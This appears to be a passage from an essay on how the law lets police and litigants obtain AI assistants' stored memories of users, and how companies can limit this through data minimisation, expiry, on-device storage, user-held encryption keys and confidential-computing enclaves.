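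Russia later imposed similar duties on online services that transmit or process users' messages. The law required them to keep the contents of messages for up to six months and data about communications for a year, and to give the security services what was needed to decrypt messages. The same court reviewed the law in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case that began when the Federal Security Service told the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. The court held that the law violated the right to private life, but Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and does not accept the court's authority.

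An operator subject to that law might have to keep chats that its users had deleted. It could argue that the storage rule does not cover a profile because a profile is not a message. But if the security services had direct access to the operator's servers, they could read the profile without giving the operator a chance to make that argument.

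## How to design memory with legal demands in mind

A company decides what its software stores, where and for how long, and who holds the encryption keys. Some of those choices make it more likely that a court will protect a summary such as "probably pregnant, plans to travel in March". Others leave the company with less to hand over, which matters because, as Pfefferkorn says of stored user data, "if you keep it, they will come". Having less to hand over is usually safer, because it works even if a judge rejects every argument about contents and third parties, and it works whether the demand comes from an American detective or a Polish prosecutor.

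### Making a summary easier to protect

The most useful step is to let users see, edit and export everything the software has concluded about them. This bears on the Fourth Amendment. Google (2026) argued in its *Chatrie* brief that the Supreme Court's old decisions on bank and telephone records concern documents the customer could not control, whereas users could review, edit and delete their Location History. Kagan also mentioned editing, but only in a parenthesis, and her main reasons did not depend on it. Editing therefore probably helps, though nobody can say how much. The ruling was also about location, not a model's description of someone. A hidden label such as "pregnancy, 0.87" gets none of this benefit unless the company also shows it to the user.

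Asking users to switch memory on could strengthen the argument that memories are contents under the statute. Google argued that location records were contents because a user who opted in had "intentionally communicated" her location so that Google could store it for her. The Supreme Court did not rule on that argument. An AI company could make the same argument about a user who turns memory on, although it fits facts she supplied better than conclusions the model drew. A prosecutor could still cite the opt-in as proof that she chose to share, but after *Chatrie* the statutory benefit probably outweighs that constitutional risk.

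Terms of service that give users ownership of their assistant's memory would support the ownership argument that Gorsuch accepts. The terms would have to mention statements the model generates about the user, because "your content" might cover only what she typed. But terms seem to hurt users more often than they help. Google's brief lists three examples. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a student had given up his rights in college Wi-Fi records by accepting a policy that allowed disclosure. A federal appeals court relied on T-Mobile's disclosure policy to reject a man's claim to privacy in his phone's location, and a Minnesota court relied partly on Dropbox's right to review files. Google thinks these decisions are wrong, and points out that a hotel guest who lets housekeeping in does not consent to a police search. The comparison is good, but a company can't count on a judge accepting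 it. Deleting any clause that gives the company a broad right to disclose data may be the most valuable edit, since a prosecutor would quote that clause.

A company can address the "solely" limit in the Stored Communications Act by keeping memory out of advertising and model training, but it has to remove the permission from its terms as well as stop the practice. If higher courts adopt the stricter reading of the limit, this step could decide whether the act protects the summary at all. If they adopt Pell and Salgado's reading, the step gives the user no extra protection under the act. It is also the most expensive of these measures for a company that relies on advertising revenue. A company that insists on training on chats could at least keep memory in a separate store with narrower terms, though a court might still look at the account as a whole.

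The conference panel that Perkins Coie describes also warned about plug-ins and layered AI agents. A court might find that a user can't reasonably expect privacy in data that many companies can access. That risk looks modest after *Chatrie*, since an email can also pass through several companies' systems. The stronger reason to limit plug-ins is that any plug-in that receives the pregnancy line may keep a copy, and the police can then send their demand to the plug-in's company instead. If the user wants a hotel in March, the assistant can send the booking service only a city and two dates.

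### Keeping less, for less time

The simplest protection is never to store inferences about users, such as "probably pregnant". This barely hinders a detective with a warrant for the messages, but it protects users much more against reverse searches. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026), by the litigator Steven Silverberg, raises the possibility that courts will compel AI companies to search all their users for behavioural patterns, writing styles or ideological leanings. A company that has never sorted its users this way can truthfully answer that it has no such records. The police would then have to ask it to create them, which is a much bigger request.

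A filter has to detect a topic before it can drop it, and careless logging of that detection can undo the benefit. If the software records "blocked: pregnancy" next to an account number, it has stored the label the filter was supposed to prevent. The software should discard the detection result, or count blocked entries without recording whose they were.

Somebody also has to check that the filter works. In 2022 Google promised to remove visits to places such as abortion clinics from Location History soon after they happened. In January 2024 the US privacy group EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Google's handling of location data did not match its public promises.

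Expiry gives each record a date on which the software deletes it. This protects a user only if the date passes before anyone requests the record, and police can be quick. In *Chatrie* they applied for the warrant 25 days after the robbery, so a 30-day limit would still have left them a few days. Expiry helps more against someone who wants a year of records, as a divorce lawyer might. A sensible design could delete what the assistant inferred after 30 days unless the user confirms it, and keep the facts the user asked it to save. Deletion also has to cover backups, search indexes and logs, and a preservation request that arrives before the records are deleted stops it for that account.

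The software has to record which messages each summary line came from so that it can delete the line when the user deletes one of those messages. Suppose a line about the user's pregnancy came from four messages. If she deletes one, the software should delete the line too, and may write a new one from the remaining three. This is better than keeping the line until all four messages are gone, because someone who deletes her question about a clinic presumably doesn't want traces of it to remain.

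Even the strict version can fail, because the model can infer "probably pregnant" again from nausea and due dates. The software would need an instruction to leave the subject alone, and that instruction would show that she wanted the subject forgotten. It would be better to keep it on her phone than on the company's server. A detective could use the list of sources to go straight to the four most revealing messages, but her lawyer could also use it to show that the model had misread them.

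Even with these measures, a court could order the company to produce her account details, the facts she saved on purpose, and anything that had not yet expired.

### How Google stopped answering geofence warrants

Google redesigned a popular product so that it could no longer answer geofence warrants, a common police demand. The company received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to figures the Supreme Court cites. The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing from a California DOJ* (2021) cites a Google report that they had recently made up over a quarter of the US warrants it received.

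Apple received far fewer geofence warrants, with 36 in 2022 and 26 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Latest Transparency Report Includes Geofence Requests From U.S. Government* (2023) reports that Apple had nothing to provide because it did not collect the information.

Google fought individual warrants before it finished changing the product. Since 2022 it has objected to more than 3,000 warrants on constitutional grounds, usually in a letter refusing to comply with the warrant as written. In over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied. One warrant that Google defeated in court covered funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico, which more than a thousand people attended. The search matched over 3,000 users in all, but not the suspect, who had not turned on Location History.

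In June 2020 Google also announced that it would delete Location History after 18 months by default. On 12 December 2023 it announced a bigger change in *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*. Google would save each user's Timeline, a map of past visits, on the user's own device, and would cut the default deletion period from 18 months to three for people turning the feature on. Users could still back up their Timeline to Google's servers, but Google would encrypt the backup so that "no one can read it, including Google".

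In its announcement, Google presented the redesign as a way to give users more control and did not mention warrants, though Pfefferkorn says the volume of warrants drove it. By July 2025 Google had moved or deleted all the Location History on its servers, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer respond to geofence warrants for that data. Almost a year later, the Court decided that such demands are searches. Alito cited the redesign as a reason not to hear the case, since he saw little point in ruling on a "now-obsolete" procedure.

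The redesign did not end all geofence warrants, because police can send them to other companies. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received some. The redesign also did not affect keyword warrants.

Still, Google's decision to move the records to users' phones is an encouraging precedent for AI companies, mainly because no American law required Google to keep them. Pfefferkorn quotes an essay by Jackie O'Neil, a Harvard law student, who wrote that police rely on companies for reverse warrants because police cannot make companies "retain or organize their data." O'Neil called such changes a stopgap, and rightly so, because a company that moves data to its users' phones can also move it back.

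### Memory on the device

Assistant memory is harder to move onto a phone than a map of past visits is. A phone can draw the map by itself, but most assistants need a large model on a server to write an answer, so some of the memory has to leave the phone with each question.

One workable design keeps the memory entries and their embeddings on the phone, searches them there, and sends only the relevant lines with each question. If the invented user asks for a hotel near the bus station, the app might send "plans to travel in March" but not "probably pregnant". The server uses that line to write the answer, then deletes both. If the server instead logs prompts for debugging or safety, the company slowly rebuilds the profile it had moved to the phone. Storage on the device protects her fully only if the server keeps nothing, or if the model is small enough to run on the phone.

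A warrant to the company would then produce her account details and whatever the server's logs contain. If she had turned on an encrypted backup, the company could hand that over too but couldn't decrypt it.

### Keys that only the user holds

Proton's *Lumo security model* describes an assistant whose stored chats the company cannot read. The user's device encrypts each message with a conversation key, encrypts the conversation keys with a master key unique to the user, and locks the master key with a key pair that only the user's password can open. The device then uploads the encrypted messages to Proton. A developer could store a memory profile the same way.

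The model still needs each question in readable form. In theory, homomorphic encryption would let a computer work on encrypted text without decrypting it, but Proton says that experiments have taken more than a day to produce a reply. Lumo instead has the device encrypt each message for the model's server, so that none of Proton's other systems can read it on the way. The server decrypts the message, writes an answer and encrypts the answer. It keeps no log and retains nothing between messages, so the device has to resend the whole conversation each time.

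A court could therefore order Proton to hand over account details and encrypted files, but not a readable copy of old chats. Future chats are less safe because the model's server holds the key to incoming messages. The absence of a log depends on how Proton runs its software, and a government with the right legal powers could order the company to start recording one user's chats. In a similar case in 2021, Swiss authorities made Proton log the IP address of an email account used by French climate activists, which it did not normally do.

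The password is another weak point. If the company hands over the encrypted files and keys, investigators can keep guessing the password for as long as they like, so a short one gives the user much less protection than the design appears to offer.

### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware is meant to protect the question while the model reads it. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the machine's own administrators are not supposed to be able to look into. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, set out how a chat with a model inside one can work:

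1. The user's device and the enclave agree on a temporary secret key.
2. The enclave proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip running in its confidential mode. This step is called attestation.
3. The two sides exchange encrypted and signed messages, each with a one-time number so that nobody can record a message and replay it.
4. The model reads the prompt and writes its answer entirely inside the enclave.

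They found the extra delay negligible for models as large as Qwen-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. Speed is therefore a weak excuse for a company not to do this.

Attestation can also cover software. The hardware signs a short code computed from the running program, and the user's device compares it with the code for an approved version before sending anything.

The best-known system of this sort is Apple's, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that the system must use personal data only to answer the request, must not retain it afterwards, even in logs, and must keep it hidden from Apple's staff during processing. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the system's later extension to Google's data centres. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware there and, for components that could leak user data, bases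 its software checks on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so early users had somewhat weaker protection. A warrant served on Google should produce nothing readable from these machines.

Two of Apple's requirements are particularly useful against legal demands. *Non-targetability* is meant to stop anyone from steering one person's requests to a compromised machine. Under *verifiable transparency*, Apple publishes every version of the software so that outside researchers can check it. If a court ordered Apple to record the invented user's requests, Apple would have to approve altered software that her phone would accept, and outsiders could inspect that software. Apple might still have to comply, but it would find it hard to do so in secret.

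A system that forgets every request also can't do some things that AI companies want to do. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review, points out that Apple can keep its promise not to retain data if it only runs models on the system, but not if it trains them there. The system also can't keep a memory between requests, so the user's device has to supply any memory each time. Sealed hardware can therefore supplement on-device or encrypted storage but can't replace it.

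The phrase "confidential computing" can also be misleading. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats protecting users' data and protecting the company's model as separate goals. A company could seal its hardware mainly to stop thieves from copying the model and still keep readable logs of every chat.

Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the engineer who created the encrypted messenger Signal, combines sealed hardware with keys held by the user. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, each user's device generates and stores the key. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, reports that the model runs in a trusted execution environment, and that users can cryptographically verify that the service is running the published open-source software. If Confer works as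 described, a warrant to it would produce account records and perhaps some unreadable files.

### One user under four designs

Suppose the invented user asked all her questions in January and has deleted nothing. A warrant for everything in her account reaches the company in mid-April, and nobody has sent a preservation request. In the expiry design, the software deletes messages and everything derived from them after 30 days, but keeps facts she asked it to save. In the on-device design, the server keeps no logs and she has no backup. In the last design, her device or an enclave writes the summary and then encrypts it.

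| Record | Profile on the company's server | Same, with 30-day expiry | Memory on her phone | Stored by the company, keys held by her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | All of them | None from January | None | Unreadable files |
| Saved fact: "Doesn't drive" | Yes | Yes | None | Unreadable file |
| Summary: "Probably pregnant, plans to travel in March" | Yes | None | None | Unreadable file |
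| Label or embedding | Yes | None | None | Unreadable file |
| Name, payment and login details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Timing matters most in the expiry column. If the detective had sent a preservation request in late January, that column would look almost the same as the first. With memory stored on the phone, the company could have preserved only account details. With user-held keys, it would have had to keep the unreadable files even if the user later deleted them, and anyone who later learned her password might be able to open them.

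A safety system could undermine the privacy of either of the last two designs. If the server scans her prompts and stores "pregnancy, 0.87" in a separate database, the police can get that label even though they can't get the chats. This mistake is easy to make because a different team may run that database.

The designs differ more sharply when police have no suspect. If police demanded a list of every user whose profile mentions pregnancy, the company could identify all of them under the first design. Under the second, it could identify only those who had raised the subject in the past month, and under the last two it would have no readable profiles to search.

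The husband's lawyer can largely ignore the table because a discovery request goes to the user, who can open her own memory no matter who stores it. Of the four designs, only expiry would leave her with less to produce, and she would have to suspend it once she expected a lawsuit.

### What these designs cost

If an assistant stores its memory only on a phone, the user can't access that memory from a laptop. Google's Timeline now has this drawback because it saves visits separately on each device. A background process that reviews months of chats, as OpenAI's does, would also have to run on the phone or in an enclave, and a phone's smaller model would probably write a worse profile. Encrypted copies can keep several devices in sync, but then the user has to manage the keys.

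People lose keys and phones, so a memory system needs a way to recover data. TechRadar's *Google Maps will soon delete your location history* warned that the move to phones would by default keep only the latest three months of a user's Timeline and erase the rest. Anyone who later lost a phone could recover the data only from a backup, and Google told users to turn off automatic deletion before turning on backup. Users therefore had to choose between being able to recover their data and having old records deleted automatically. For encrypted memory, a written recovery code is probably the best solution, though police searching a house may find that too.

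Abuse is harder to detect if the company cannot read the chats. OpenAI found the Florida man who was planning to kill his former girlfriend because it scans conversations. With the designs in the last two columns, it could have found him only if the phone or an enclave had run the scan. An enclave could run a detector and release only alerts, which might be a reasonable compromise for a few grave dangers if the company published the rules. But every alert would send a model's inference about a user out of a system that the company had promised would send nothing, and governments would ask for alerts on more categories of content.

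Some serious crimes would also go unsolved. Without the keyword search, the Denver arson might have been one of them, although police can still use witnesses, cameras and seized phones. Innocent people can lose evidence too. A woman accused of planning a crime might want her old chats to show what she was really asking about. User-held keys are better than expiry here because she can still open the chats and choose to produce them.

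A company that is in a lawsuit, or expects one, cannot simply start deleting relevant data, and a preservation order like the one against OpenAI overrides its normal deletion schedule. Adopting automatic expiry early, as an ordinary privacy measure, is much easier. Encryption keys held by users reduce the conflict between preservation and privacy, since the company can obey an order to keep files that it can't read. But a British technical capability notice could require the company to remain able to read them.

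The United States has no clear equivalent to the British notice. In 2016 the FBI got an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no appeals court decided whether such an order was lawful.

If memory moves to the phone, the phone becomes the obvious thing to seize. Police generally need a warrant to search one, even after an arrest, but many people hand over their passcodes when asked, and officers at the US border often need no warrant. American courts disagree about whether a judge can force a suspect to reveal a passcode. The user at least knows when police have taken her phone, whereas a court order can bar an AI company for months from telling her about a demand for her data. A separate passcode for the memory page and a short expiry for memories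 stored on the phone would limit what a search exposes, and both are far easier to build than an enclave.
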